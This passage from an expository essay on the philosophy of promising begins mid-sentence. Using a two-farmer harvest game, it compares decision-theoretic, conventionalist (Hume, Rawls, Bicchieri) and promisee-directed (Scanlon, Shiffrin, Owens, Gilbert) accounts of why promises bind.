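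By tomorrow, when a resolute man has to keep his promise, he will already have been helped. He says that he is choosing between 2 for keeping his promise and 0 for getting no help, because people won't help a man who doesn't stick to his plans. His critic says that the help can no longer be lost, so he is choosing between 2 for keeping his promise and 3 for breaking it.

Gauthier later adopted a view close to McClennen's. Uzan-Milofsky reports that from 1993 Gauthier no longer defended the details of *Morals by Agreement* and tried again within McClennen's framework. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) proposes that a person should carry out a plan as long as he does better by completing it than he would have done if he had never adopted it. The second farmer passes this test, because he gets 2 by keeping his promise and would have got 0 if he had never made it. So does the person who drinks the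 toxin, who is ill but a million dollars richer. The farmer who threatened to trample his neighbour's field fails it. If the threat doesn't work, carrying it out leaves him with −1, whereas he would have had 0 if he had never made it. Backward induction rules out both the promise and the threat, whereas Gauthier's test rules out only the threat.

Michael Bratman, who made plans central to the philosophy of action, thinks this goes too far. He agrees that people need stable intentions, since they couldn't organise their lives if they constantly reconsidered everything. But in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he asks how a person will feel when the plan is over. Someone who resolves to drink only one glass of wine at dinner may want a second, but will be glad the next day that he refused it. Someone who drinks the toxin will just wish that he hadn't. Once at sea,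 our emigrant would also wish that he hadn't kept his promise, so on Bratman's test he has no reason to stick to his plan.

Another defence of keeping the promise comes from decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a version of the hitchhiker in which the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The reward is $1,000, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1 million. A man who would pay can expect to lose about $11,000, mostly because of the small chance that the driver misjudges him. One who wouldn't pay can expect to lose $990,000. Under their theory, a person should choose as though he were deciding the result of his way of reasoning everywhere it matters, including in the driver's prediction of him. He therefore pays, even once he is safe in town. A critic can still object that, by then, refusing to pay can't put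 him back in the desert.

These writers would all agree that reliable people do better when others can tell they are reliable. They disagree about whether "rational" should describe single acts or ways of choosing, and it is hard to see what fact could settle that. The first farmer can decide without an answer, because he will help if he thinks the second farmer will help him tomorrow, whether or not philosophers would call the second farmer's choice rational.

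### Feelings that show

The first farmer needs some way to recognise a man who will keep his word, and that man needs some way to become one. Heath (1996) complains in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that Gauthier never specifies a mechanism by which people could constrain their future choices. The economist Robert Frank had already suggested one in *Passions within Reason* (1988), where he argued that emotions can commit people to acts that self-interest would rule out at the time. If guilt at breaking his word would lower the second farmer's payoff by more than 1, he would rather help. He also can't switch the guilt off once his neighbour has done the work, which answers MacIntosh's worry that he would drop the disposition to keep his word as soon as it had served its purpose.

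Feelings are also hard to fake. Few people can blush on purpose or control all the small muscles that make a smile look genuine. Frank asks readers to imagine losing an envelope of cash, with their name and address on it, at a crowded concert. He then asks whether they can think of someone, other than a close relative, who would certainly return it. People who say yes have usually never seen that person in such a situation, so they must think they can judge character in some other way.

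But if people trust those who look honest, cheats can gain by looking honest too. Frank therefore expects honest people and cheats to exist side by side. Suppose that in the harvest game a reliable man looks honest 80 per cent of the time and a cheat 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, if fewer than 20 per cent of promisors are reliable, the first farmer shouldn't help even a man who looks honest. If between 20 and 60 per cent are reliable, he should help only those who look honest, and reliable men then do better than cheats. Above 60 per cent, he should help everyone, because even a man who doesn't look honest is more than one-third likely to keep his word. Cheats then do better, getting 3 while reliable men get 2. If the more successful type spreads, a community where more than 20 per cent are reliable at the start will settle at about 60 per cent.

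In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. They let small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma once. About 26 per cent of the players defected. The rate was 57 per cent among players whose partner had expected them to defect, and 19 per cent among those whose partner had expected them to cooperate. These figures imply that the players trusted about nine in ten cooperators and six in ten defectors. That ratio, about 1.5, is roughly the point at which a promisor in the harvest game begins to gain from being reliable.

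People do worse at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of about two hundred studies and found that people believed 61 per cent of true statements and 53 per cent of lies. The ratio is only 1.15, so if others could read a promisor no more accurately than that, he would do better to be a cheat. However, most of the people in those studies were watching or listening to strangers they couldn't question, and the liars usually had little at stake. The first farmer, by contrast, has lived next to his neighbour for years and can ask him about tomorrow face to face.

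## Does the duty to keep promises come from a social practice?

Frank's honest farmer keeps his word because he would feel guilty if he broke it. Most people would say he should feel guilty, since he has a duty to help his neighbour. But it is hard to say where that duty came from, since he owed his neighbour nothing until he said a few words promising a day's work.

Murphy (2025) writes in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* that most philosophers before Hume took the duty to keep promises to be part of natural law, and that writers such as Hugo Grotius used promises to explain why people must respect property and obey the law. Hume thought the duty itself needed explaining. He held that it exists only because people have a convention, or shared practice, of making and keeping promises. Philosophers call views of this kind conventionalist.

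### Hume's puzzle

Hume argues that if something in the promisor's mind creates the duty, it must be the act of willing the duty itself. He rules out a resolution to help, because a resolution alone doesn't bind anyone, and a desire to help, because people can promise to do things they openly dislike. He also rules out willing the promised act, because the will affects only what we do now and the promised act is in the future.

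Hume thinks it is absurd that we could create a duty just by willing it. He holds that we have a duty to do something if neglecting it would arouse a certain kind of displeasure in us, and we can no more change our feelings by an act of will than we can move the planets. He adds in a footnote that this is even clearer if reason discovers what is right, because a promise changes nothing in the world for reason to discover. He concludes that two people who had never lived in society couldn't make promises even if they could read each other's minds, because neither would find anything in the other's for a promise to express.

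Hume's second argument starts from the claim that every natural duty has a motive behind it other than the sense of duty. Parents, for example, look after their children out of affection and would do so even if they had never heard of duty. But Hume can find no natural inclination to keep promises as such. Someone who thought that promises imposed no duty would feel no urge to keep them, so he concludes that the duty can't be natural.

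The way people treat the words "I promise" supports Hume. A man who says them while secretly intending to break his promise is still bound, but a man who doesn't understand them or is obviously joking is not. So the duty can't come from an act of will, since the first man is bound without one, or from the words alone, since the others said them and are not bound. Hume finds these rules easy to explain if people invented promising for their own convenience, since nobody could rely on a promise that a secret thought could cancel. Otherwise, he says, the power of the words is as mysterious as transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

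### Interest first, then feeling

Hume explains the duty in two stages. People first learn from experience that they all do better if they can exchange services at different times. They then settle on a form of words by which a speaker accepts that his neighbours will stop trusting him if he doesn't do what he said. Once others understand the words, anyone who uses them has a selfish reason to perform. This practice can arise without an earlier promise to keep promises. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume gives the example of two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything.

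Moral feeling develops later, as people see that the practice serves everyone and so come to approve of those who keep their word and disapprove of those who don't. Parents and politicians encourage this feeling.

The second stage has to cover the cases the first leaves out. Liberman (2020) imagines a traveller who persuades the people of a remote town to give him their cash, promises to repay them and disappears. He will never need their trust again, so self-interest gives him no reason to pay. Hume can still say the traveller does wrong, because people who have learned to value promise-keeping disapprove of what he does.

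Hume uses the convention to explain how people came to have moral feelings about promises, without assuming that they already had a duty to the convention or to the people who take part in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with later theories, which base the duty to keep a promise on such a prior duty.

### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard modern account of convention in *Convention* (1969), with coordination problems in mind, such as which side of the road to drive on. A regular way of behaving is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would have followed just as willingly if everyone else had, and all this must be common knowledge. A driver in a country where people keep left therefore prefers to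 keep left even without a sense of duty.

Among neighbours who deal with each other every year, keeping a promise can be in a person's own interest because breaking it can leave him worse off. If two farmers agree to help each other with a single harvest, however, the one whose turn to help comes second gains by breaking his promise, even if everybody else keeps theirs. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) draws a similar distinction between coordinating conventions, in which each person benefits from following the rules himself, and cooperative practices such as queuing, in which he benefits because other people follow them.

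In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how social norms can work in these harder cases. On her account, a norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must think that enough others expect them to follow it, an expectation they must regard as legitimate. Some people must also believe that others may punish them for breaking the rule.

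In Bicchieri's model, a person who breaks a norm loses *k* times the greatest harm his breach does to anyone else, where *k* measures how much he cares about the norm. If the second farmer breaks his promise after receiving help, his neighbour gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Breaking the promise is then worth 3 − 3*k* to the second farmer and keeping it is worth 2, so he keeps it if *k* is at least 1/3.

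A farmer with *k* = 0.5, for example, would get 1.5 from breach and would rather help, even if he were about to emigrate. But if he came to think that nobody else in the district kept promises, or that nobody expected him to, the norm would no longer apply to him and breach would be worth 3 again. The norm therefore differs from the guilt in Frank's theory, which a man might feel whatever his neighbours did.

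### Rules that make a promise possible

A norm can explain why people keep promises without showing that they ought to. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the political philosopher Rawls (1955) took up the moral question while defending utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is the good or harm that results. Critics said a utilitarian would break any promise if breaking it did slightly more good. For example, if the second farmer could do 3.1 units of good in a third man's field tomorrow, he would go there instead of doing 3 units of good for the neighbour who had helped him.

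Some utilitarians are said to have argued that each broken promise does further harm by weakening the valuable practice of promising. W. D. Ross answered that a single breach does the practice little harm, and that a secret one does none. Suppose a son promises his dying father to divide the estate in a certain way, and nobody else hears him. Breaking that promise can't make anyone trust promises less, yet the son seems as bound as anyone else who makes a promise.

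Rawls thinks both sides make the same mistake. They assume that because we can judge a practice by its results, a person acting within it may decide each case by results too. In baseball, a batter gets three strikes. He might argue that the game would be better with four, but if he asked for a fourth today because it would be best on the whole, people would think he was joking. Without the rules, he couldn't strike out at all, and would just be a man swinging a piece of wood. Similarly, saying "I promise" counts as promising only where the practice exists. The practice is meant to stop the promisor from reconsidering the case on its merits, so that other people can make plans. He may plead that keeping his word would have terrible results, but not that breaking it would be slightly better.

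The son is therefore bound as a promisor, whether or not anyone will find out. Rawls thinks that if the son asks whether the practice should make an exception for secret promises, he will decide against it. With such an exception, dying people could no longer get a kind of promise they often want.

But a batter who doesn't care about baseball can stop playing. The son may know what the rules of promising require and still ask why he has to obey them. Murphy makes the related point that the benefits of any good practice give us reason to welcome it and not to undermine it, but don't by themselves turn its rules into moral duties.

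### Free-riding on other people's honesty

Rawls later supplied the missing step with his principle of fairness. A person must do his part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. A practice that held people to words they spoke in their sleep would presumably fail the first condition. A person meets the second by making a promise.

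In the harvest game, the second farmer gets help because his neighbour believes him, and his neighbour believes him because people there generally keep their word. If he then stays at home instead of helping in return, he has used their honesty without contributing any of his own. This free-riding is unfair even if nobody finds out and the practice survives unharmed. The principle therefore covers the emigrant, the traveller and the son.

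Rawls's account also addresses a regress that troubled the philosopher H. A. Prichard. An agreement seems to bind people only if they have already agreed to keep their agreements, which would itself require an earlier agreement. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), first published in 1971, explains the obligation through a just practice and the principle of fairness, neither of which depends on an actual earlier agreement. Rawls argues only that people would accept the principle if they were choosing fair terms for living together.

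Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness by imagining a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of 365 residents spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. You have enjoyed listening, and you think the system is worth a day of your time, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick doubts that you must give up your day when your turn comes. His example counts against the idea that merely receiving a benefit creates a duty. It is a much weaker objection to Rawls's account of promises, because the second farmer chose to use the practice of promising to get his corn in.

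### Who has a right to complain?

A more serious objection comes from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks conventionalists misidentify the victim. If breaking a promise is wrong because it exploits a shared practice, then everyone who supports the practice should have the same complaint. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that everyone would also be owed an apology and have the right to forgive. But we think the apology and the right to forgive belong to the promisee. In *Promising by Normative Assurance*, Passi (2023) gives the example of a man who promises to water his mother's flowers and doesn't. Only his mother can forgive him, although a bystander can disapprove.

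The content of a promise doesn't determine whom I wrong by breaking it. If I promise you that I'll drive you to the shop and then don't come, I wrong you, but if I made that promise to your sister instead, I wrong her. I free-ride on the practice of promising equally in both cases, so the principle of fairness can't explain why the victim differs.

Murphy, who defends Hume's position, agrees that a conventionalist must deny that the duty is owed to the promisee, however natural it is to think so. One of his examples shows why he might accept this. On Sunday, Kurt agrees to work for Bert the next day, and Bert agrees to repay him with a day's work on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him on Tuesday, so he calls the deal off. Bert has done nothing yet and has missed no chance to make other plans. He is no worse off than he was that morning, and Kurt saves a day's work.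 If we consider only these two men, it is hard to see why Kurt should have to go through with the deal. Murphy concludes that a general power to bind oneself would be desirable only because people's general acceptance of it would have good effects.

*Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* tries to base the duty on a social practice while preserving the promisee's special claim. Rawls's principle covers what people owe because they benefit from a practice. But people also contribute to the practice by following its rules, which gives them a claim to the benefits the rules provide. Some of these benefits are general, such as being able to make promises at all, and others are specific. When Adolphus promises to take Lionel to the shop, the rules entitle Lionel to rely on the lift. A stranger who keeps her own promises can demand that Adolphus follow the rules of promising, but she can't count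 on the lift because Lionel may release Adolphus at any time, so only Lionel has a claim to it.

This explains why you have a complaint in one case and your sister has one in the other. But it makes the promisee's claim depend on his own record as a contributor. If the first farmer had broken every promise he ever made, he would seem to have no such claim on his neighbour, even after spending a day working in the neighbour's field. Most of us would think less of him but still say his neighbour owed him the help.

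### The hybrid view

Wallace and Kolodny (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, combine the social practice with a duty owed directly to the promisee. Scanlon thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because the promisor has deliberately led someone to count on him. Wallace and Kolodny argue that this account is circular when the promisor has no other reason to keep the promise. The first farmer will count on his neighbour's help only if he thinks his neighbour has a duty to give it, but on Scanlon's theory the neighbour has that duty only if the first farmer is counting on him.

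On this account, the practice of promising breaks the circle. The second farmer has a duty not to free-ride on other people's promise-keeping, which gives his neighbour a reason to expect help. That expectation creates a second duty, owed to the neighbour in particular, so breaking the promise violates both duties.

Van Roojen and Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, both argue that Scanlon can answer the charge of circularity. If they are right, he doesn't need the practice to answer it. The hybrid view also has trouble with promises that nobody believes. In Passi's example, Abe, an unreliable friend, promises to help an artist install his work at an exhibition. The artist wants the help and accepts, but doesn't expect Abe to come. Over the next few weeks Abe proves dependable, so the artist decides not to pay someone else. If Abe then stays away, he seems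 to wrong the artist. But the promise itself produced no expectation, so on the hybrid view the second duty never arose and only the general duty not to free-ride remains. Counting the later expectation would create a different problem, because Abe could then acquire the duty without knowing it.

### Promises without a practice

If promises bind only where a practice exists, it is hard to explain how the practice began. The first people to make promises had no practice to free-ride on and so, on Rawls's account, no duty to keep their word. Van Roojen thinks a conventionalist has to say that enough of them mistakenly believed they were bound, and that this created a practice that has bound everybody since.

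Hume has a better answer. The first promisors could have kept their word out of self-interest, as neighbours do when they want help again next year, and nobody had to be mistaken. Rawls can accept this history because he says the practice may have come about in any way. It is less useful to Wallace and Kolodny because, as van Roojen notes, they define promising as a practice in which people signal that they already recognise a moral duty to keep their promises, and people who kept their word only out of self-interest weren't doing that.

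Scanlon describes a case where there is still no practice. Two hunters from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river. One has thrown a spear across and the other a boomerang, so each has the other's weapon. They manage to make clear that each will return what he has. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), Scanlon concludes that if one man gets his weapon back by misleading the other and then walks off with both, he acts wrongly, although they share no convention.

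That seems right, but a conventionalist can accept it. The cheated hunter lost his weapon by acting on what the other led him to believe, and harming someone by misleading him may well be wrong with or without a practice of promising. A harder test would be a hunter who changes his mind before either weapon has crossed the river, as Kurt did on Sunday evening. It is much less obvious that he owes the other man anything, and a practice seems to make the most difference here. The second farmer's case is more like the first hunter's. His neighbour has already spent a day in his field, so he probably does wrong if he stays at home, even if Hume is right that a promise needs a convention.

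### Where people will keep their promises

Rawls's theory is about duty, and it predicts how people will act only if we add that they care about being fair. Bicchieri's theory does predict how people will act. Suppose a quarter of the people in a village always keep their promises and a quarter never do. The other half keep theirs if they think at least half the village keeps its promises and expects them to do the same. If this middle group believes that, three quarters of the village keep their promises, and if it doesn't, only a quarter do, so the group turns out to be right either way.

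The first farmer needs a better than one-in-three chance of getting help in return. He would therefore help a random villager in the first case but not in the second, even though the people, crops and penalties could be identical. In the pessimistic village, hardly anyone would help first, so people would rarely get to discover that their neighbours were better than they feared.

News about other people's conduct should also matter. Someone who cares only about reputation considers who will hear of their own breach and how those people will respond. Someone who follows a norm may stop keeping promises after learning that many others break theirs, even if the penalty for a breach hasn't changed. If nobody would find out about a breach, a norm follower may still keep a promise because they believe people rightly expect it. They probably won't if they also need to fear punishment.

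*A Practical Theory of Promising* (2016) argues from empirical evidence that promising is a social norm in this sense, and uses the theory to explain why campaigns against female genital cutting in parts of Africa have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The campaigns rely on promises to give up the practice. If a family continues because it thinks its neighbours will continue and will disapprove of anyone who stops, a private promise to a campaigner does little to change its situation. But if many families promise in front of one another, this could change what they all expect.

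Hume's theory suggests that promise-keeping may outlast the conditions that produced it. Bicchieri's farmer stops keeping promises when he no longer expects others to keep theirs, but a farmer whose parents taught him to be ashamed of breaking his word may keep it for years among people who don't keep theirs.

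## Is the duty owed to the promisee apart from any practice?

If the second farmer stays at home tomorrow, his neighbour will probably say, "You told me you'd come, and I counted on you," rather than accuse him of exploiting the practice of promising. Many philosophers think the neighbour's complaint is the right one. They trace the duty to what happened between the two men, so that it would bind the second farmer even if nobody else had ever made a promise.

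### Giving someone an assurance

The best-known account of this kind is Scanlon's, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He begins with a general duty not to mislead people about what we are going to do. Someone who has raised a false expectation can often satisfy this duty with a timely warning. Scanlon's Principle F states when a warning isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes its six conditions, which come to this in the harvest game:

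1. The second farmer voluntarily and deliberately leads his neighbour to expect his help tomorrow, unless the neighbour lets him off.
2. He knows that his neighbour wants to be sure of it.
3. He is trying to make him sure, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. The neighbour knows that he has these aims and beliefs.
5. The second farmer means him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. The neighbour knows that as well.

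If all six hold, the second farmer must come, unless his neighbour agrees to his staying away or he has some special justification.

Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject this principle, because people have good reason to want assurances, and a speaker who doesn't want to be bound can add that he may change his mind. The second farmer led his neighbour to count on him, so he owes the duty to his neighbour in particular, which practice theories have trouble explaining.

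The promisee doesn't have to act on the assurance to be owed the duty. In one of Scanlon's examples, Harold asks a friend not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. He would do nothing differently if she refused to promise, but if she promises and then tells them, she seems to wrong him. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that a promise invites the promisee to rely on the promisor by making plans around what the promisor will do. The example is awkward for her account because Harold has no plans to make.

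Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, think that a promise invites trust, which is more than believing that the promisor will act or planning on it. The promisor asks the promisee to have faith in his character, at least regarding one act that matters to the promisee. If the promisee accepts and the promisor then fails to act, the promisor betrays a trust he asked for.

One of their examples is meant to show that an assurance alone doesn't bind. A barman called Wilko asks Gazza, a regular, whether he is leaving town for a new job. Gazza says truthfully that he wouldn't take the job if he got it, and Wilko is glad to hear it. If Gazza later changes his mind, he may owe Wilko a warning, but he surely doesn't have to turn the job down.

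Friedrich and Southwood's case against Thomson is weaker. In their example, two prisoners need each other's help to escape, and each invites the other to rely on him, though neither cares about the other's character. Friedrich and Southwood think that either prisoner can back out if he says so before the other has acted on the plan, whereas a promisor can't free himself by giving notice. But it is hard to describe the prisoners' agreement without making it sound like an exchange of promises.

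### Which comes first, the trust or the duty?

Wallace and Kolodny argue that Scanlon's account is circular because of the first condition of Principle F. That condition isn't met until the first farmer expects his neighbour's help. Until then the neighbour has no duty to help, so the duty can't be the farmer's reason for expecting help. Wallace and Kolodny use the practice of promising to supply another reason, but Scanlon thinks his account doesn't need the practice.

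Scanlon's solution starts from what a promisor conveys. On his analysis, "I promise to help you" has the same effect as "I will help you. Trust me." The speaker claims a definite intention to help and shows that he knows it would be wrong not to help once the listener is convinced. Van Roojen argues that this intention gives the first farmer some reason to expect help. That expectation makes Principle F apply, and the resulting duty gives the farmer a further reason to expect help.

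Wallace and Kolodny had already argued that a duty to be truthful can't explain the duty to keep a promise, because it requires a speaker to say what he believes but not to make it come true. If the second farmer honestly intends to come when he says he will, but changes his mind once his own corn is in, he hasn't lied.

Van Roojen replies that a weak reason is enough to begin with. He compares promising to one of Schelling's puzzles, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Most people who tried it chose Grand Central Station. Each had reason to go there only if the other would, yet the choice seems sensible.

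Suppose the second farmer would feel guilty about letting down a neighbour who was certain he would come. The neighbour knows only that this guilt would be somewhere between 0 and 6, with every value equally likely. If the neighbour is half certain, the guilt is half as large. The second farmer comes if the guilt he would feel is greater than the 1 he would gain by staying at home.

If the neighbour starts with a 30 per cent expectation of help, then in 44 per cent of cases the cost is above 1, so he should raise his expectation to 44 per cent. That justifies raising it again to about 63 per cent, and it settles at about 79 per cent, well above the third he needs to make helping worthwhile. But if he starts at 20 per cent, the same reasoning takes him down to 17 per cent and then to zero. So the circularity defeats a promisor only when he has almost no trust to begin with.

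The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another solution, suggested by Abraham Roth. He thinks that a promisee intends the promised act by accepting the promise, and that people don't need evidence to believe they will do what they intend. For example, I can believe I'll take a walk simply because I have decided to. But it is less clear that I can intend another person's act, such as what my neighbour will do tomorrow.

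### A power to bind oneself

Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, avoids the circle by denying that the promisee has to believe the promisor will perform. She argues that the promisor creates the duty directly, by communicating that he means to take it on. Hume thought this was absurd. Shiffrin replies that people do something similar whenever they give consent. A patient makes it permissible for a doctor to examine her just by agreeing to it, and hardly anyone finds that mysterious.

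A normative power is the ability to change rights and duties by an act intended to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Raz's view that people have such a power if it is valuable for them to have it. The power to promise gives them more control over their lives. Someone who decides to write a symphony closes off some options to open up others, and a promise does the same for projects that need other people. Raz also thinks that a promise gives the promisor an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard most considerations against keeping it, so the second farmer shouldn't even consider whether he would rather spend the day packing.

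In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) argues that people often ask for promises because they want authority over what someone else does, for its own sake. He thinks most theories wrongly assume that promisees want information about what will happen. If both farmers were decent men who always returned favours, the first could rely on that without a promise. Yet decent people still ask each other for promises, which Owens explains by their desire for authority. If you promise me a lift home, I can insist on it even if you now think the walk would do me good.

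He supports this by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose you will enjoy tomorrow's party only if I stay away. I tell you that I'd love to go, but my doctor says the side effects of a vaccine will keep me in bed for two days. This may reassure you more than a promise would. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, I am free to go, perhaps after warning you, whereas I wouldn't be if I had promised to stay away.

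A promise can make someone less likely to do what they promised. Some people hate being bound so much that they are more likely to give you a lift if you don't make them promise. If they do promise, they are still bound, so the duty can't depend on whether the promise raised your expectations.

The first farmer doesn't fit Owens's account very well, since he only wants his corn harvested. But Owens allows that people use promises for many purposes and claims only that promising exists because it serves the interest in authority.

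Shiffrin begins with friends instead of strangers. A woman wants to move to another city, but only if her friend comes too. He is inclined to go but has attractive alternatives. If he can't make promises, he can only tell her what he currently intends. She may then keep trying to persuade him, offer him favours or give up the plan to protect herself, and any of these could damage the friendship. If he promises, he gives her the decision and they can stop discussing it. Shiffrin concludes that people couldn't have decent close relationships as equals without the power to promise.

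Critics object that this argument shows why the power to promise would be useful, but not that anyone has it. A farmer would benefit from a power to stop hail, but that doesn't mean he has one. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman calls the inference from the power's usefulness to its existence a "transcendental step". Shiffrin admits that she gives no direct account of how the power is possible.

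The comparison with hail isn't quite fair, though, because what people owe one another may well depend on what they have reason to want, whereas hail falls regardless. Scanlon defends Principle F in a similar way, by appealing to people's reasons for wanting assurance. Shiffrin adds that anyone who doubts the power can still accept that it is wrong to ask for someone's trust and then act against it, which brings her close to Friedrich and Southwood.

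Shiffrin also considers the objection that she has shown only that people have a duty to set up a practice of promising. She doubts that her view and the critic's would then differ much, because people would owe it to each other as individuals to have the practice. But this reply concedes quite a lot, because two people in a place without the practice would have a duty to start one, and it isn't obvious that either would yet have a duty to keep his word.

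### A commitment that belongs to two people

Margaret Gilbert holds that the promisor and promisee create the duty together. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them both and both know that this has happened. In the harvest game, the farmers jointly commit to a plan in which the second helps tomorrow. Because the commitment is also his neighbour's, the second farmer can't drop it by changing his mind, as he could if he had merely decided to help.

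Stephen Darwall holds that people have the standing to make claims on each other before anyone promises anything. He compares a promise to a gift, which the other person must be free to refuse. In Passi's example, a boss promises a subordinate that he will have sex with her if she ever changes her mind. If promises didn't need acceptance, she could decline only the performance, but she wants to reject the offer itself. Like Shiffrin, Darwall doesn't explain the standing to make claims by anything more basic.

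### A deathbed and a bad debtor

Friedrich and Southwood give the example of Frank, who is dying and has long wanted his wife, Emily, to make peace with their daughter. Emily tells him that she will and asks him to trust her. He thanks her and dies. Most people would say that she wrongs him if she doesn't try.

Friedrich and Southwood can explain this easily, because Emily invited Frank's trust and he gave it. Scanlon probably can too. Critics object that the dead can't be disappointed, but Emily met the conditions of Principle F while Frank was alive, and they don't require him to live long enough to find out what she does. Thomson has more trouble explaining it, because Emily and Frank both knew that he would make no more plans.

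Owens has a different problem, because he explains the duty by the promisee's authority. Friedrich and Southwood think it would be pointless to give Frank authority over something he won't be there to decide, and Liberman points out that nobody holds that authority once Frank is dead. Owens could reply that Frank held it briefly and never released Emily, but then the duty outlasts the authority that is supposed to explain it. Gilbert faces a similar question about a joint commitment after one of the two parties has died.

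The hardest case for Scanlon is a promisor whom nobody believes. His example is a friend who borrows money and promises to repay it, but has broken so many promises that the lender doesn't expect to see it again. Scanlon accepts that Principle F creates no duty here and suggests that the borrower should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin objects that gratitude doesn't usually require people to return a gift, and that the lender can make clear that the money isn't one. It would also be harsh if someone with a bad record could no longer make binding promises, since they would have no way to show that they had learned to keep them. Encarnacion defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but agrees that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises.

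To avoid the circle, Passi proposes that a promise gives "normative assurance". Abe is too unreliable to convince his artist friend that he will come to the exhibition, but he can convince him that staying away would wrong him. Passi thinks a promise gives this second kind of assurance. The account may be circular in a new way, however, because the artist needs a reason to believe that Abe would wrong him, and he can't use the duty as that reason if the duty arises from his belief.

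In Friedrich and Southwood's example, an unfaithful husband promises to reform, and his wife gives him one last chance though she isn't convinced. Friedrich and Southwood think he is bound because she accepted his invitation to trust him. But they also say that nobody can really invite trust when he knows the invitation has no chance of being accepted, so a man everyone has completely given up on couldn't promise. Raz, Owens and Shiffrin have the simplest explanation, which is that a borrower has to repay because he promised to, whatever the lender expects.

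Liberman covers both cases differently. On this account, a promisor expresses a resolution to do something if the promisee accepts, and expressing it binds him whether or not he is sincere. Frank's death and the lender's doubts don't change what Emily and the borrower expressed. But Liberman has to show that such a resolution creates a moral duty, and Hume denied that any resolution does.

### Promises made to robbers and promises to do wrong

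Suppose a robber releases a traveller in exchange for a promise to bring him money tomorrow. Hobbes thinks the traveller owes the money, but Hume disagrees. Scanlon's Principle F applies only to people who act voluntarily, so he can agree with Hume if a promise made to stay alive doesn't count as voluntary.

The case is harder for those who believe in a normative power, because the traveller does intend to bind himself, hoping to get away by doing so. Raz could reply that people control their lives better if forced promises aren't binding, since robbers then have less reason to extract them. But once the robber has caught him, the traveller would want the power to bind himself, like the prisoner whose kidnapper has lost his nerve. So the reply works only if we judge the power by how it affects people in general, before anyone knows who will be robbed.

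Darwall could say that the robber denies the traveller the standing that promising depends on. Gilbert would need a further condition, because two people can openly express readiness to commit themselves even if one is threatening the other.

A promise to do wrong raises a different problem. Suppose the second farmer promises to repay today's help by helping his neighbour steal a cow. He clearly shouldn't do it, either because something more important defeats his duty to keep the promise or because the promise never created a duty. Liberman notes that most philosophers think a promise creates a *pro tanto* duty, one that holds unless it is defeated in this way. Scanlon's exception for a special justification would allow a duty to be defeated, and so would Raz's view that a promise excludes most but not all opposing reasons.

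If the promise created a duty that something else outweighed, we would expect the promisor to owe his neighbour something for breaking it, such as an apology or compensation for the missing cow. Owing either seems absurd, so it is more plausible that there was no duty. Owens and Shiffrin can explain this, because they hold that a promisor hands over a decision, and he can't hand over the decision to take someone else's cow when it isn't his to make. But he has had a day's work from his neighbour, and may owe him an honest day's work in return.

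### Letting the promisor off

A promisee can release the promisor from his duty just by saying so, but the promisor can't cancel it himself by giving notice or paying compensation. Scanlon's Principle F includes this power of release, which fits his theory because someone who no longer wants an assurance has no complaint if it fails. Owens's theory needs no separate explanation of release. If the promise gives the first farmer the right to decide whether his neighbour comes, he can use that right to excuse his neighbour from coming. Release is harder for Gilbert to explain, since a commitment that belongs to two people would seem to need both of them to end it. Perhaps the plan they commit themselves to includes a term that lets the promisee end the commitment alone.

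Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". Some philosophers accept this, but others, including Liberman, think a personal vow can bind someone who has no power to cancel it.

A dead promisee can't release the promisor. If Emily finds that a reunion would badly hurt her daughter, she can't ask Frank, who is dead, to reconsider. Van Roojen suggests adding a clause to Principle F for cases in which we know that the promisee would have released us. Shiffrin describes a parent who commits to setting up a trust fund for his child even if the child later tries to refuse it. She isn't sure whether this is a promise or something more like a vow.

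### Who can make a promise?

These theories also disagree about who is able to promise.

| Theory | What the promisor has to do | Who can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | Try to assure the promisee, with good reason to think he has succeeded | Someone the promisee clearly won't believe |
| Thomson | Invite the promisee to make plans around what he will do | Someone who can't understand or offer such an invitation |
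| Friedrich and Southwood | Invite trust, understanding what it involves | Infants, and people known to be entirely selfish |
| Owens | Intend to take on a duty, and communicate that intention | Someone who doesn't realise that he is promising |
| Gilbert | Openly express readiness for a joint commitment | Someone who can't form or share such an intention |
| Darwall | Accept that the promisee can hold him to account | Someone who can't answer to another person's claims |

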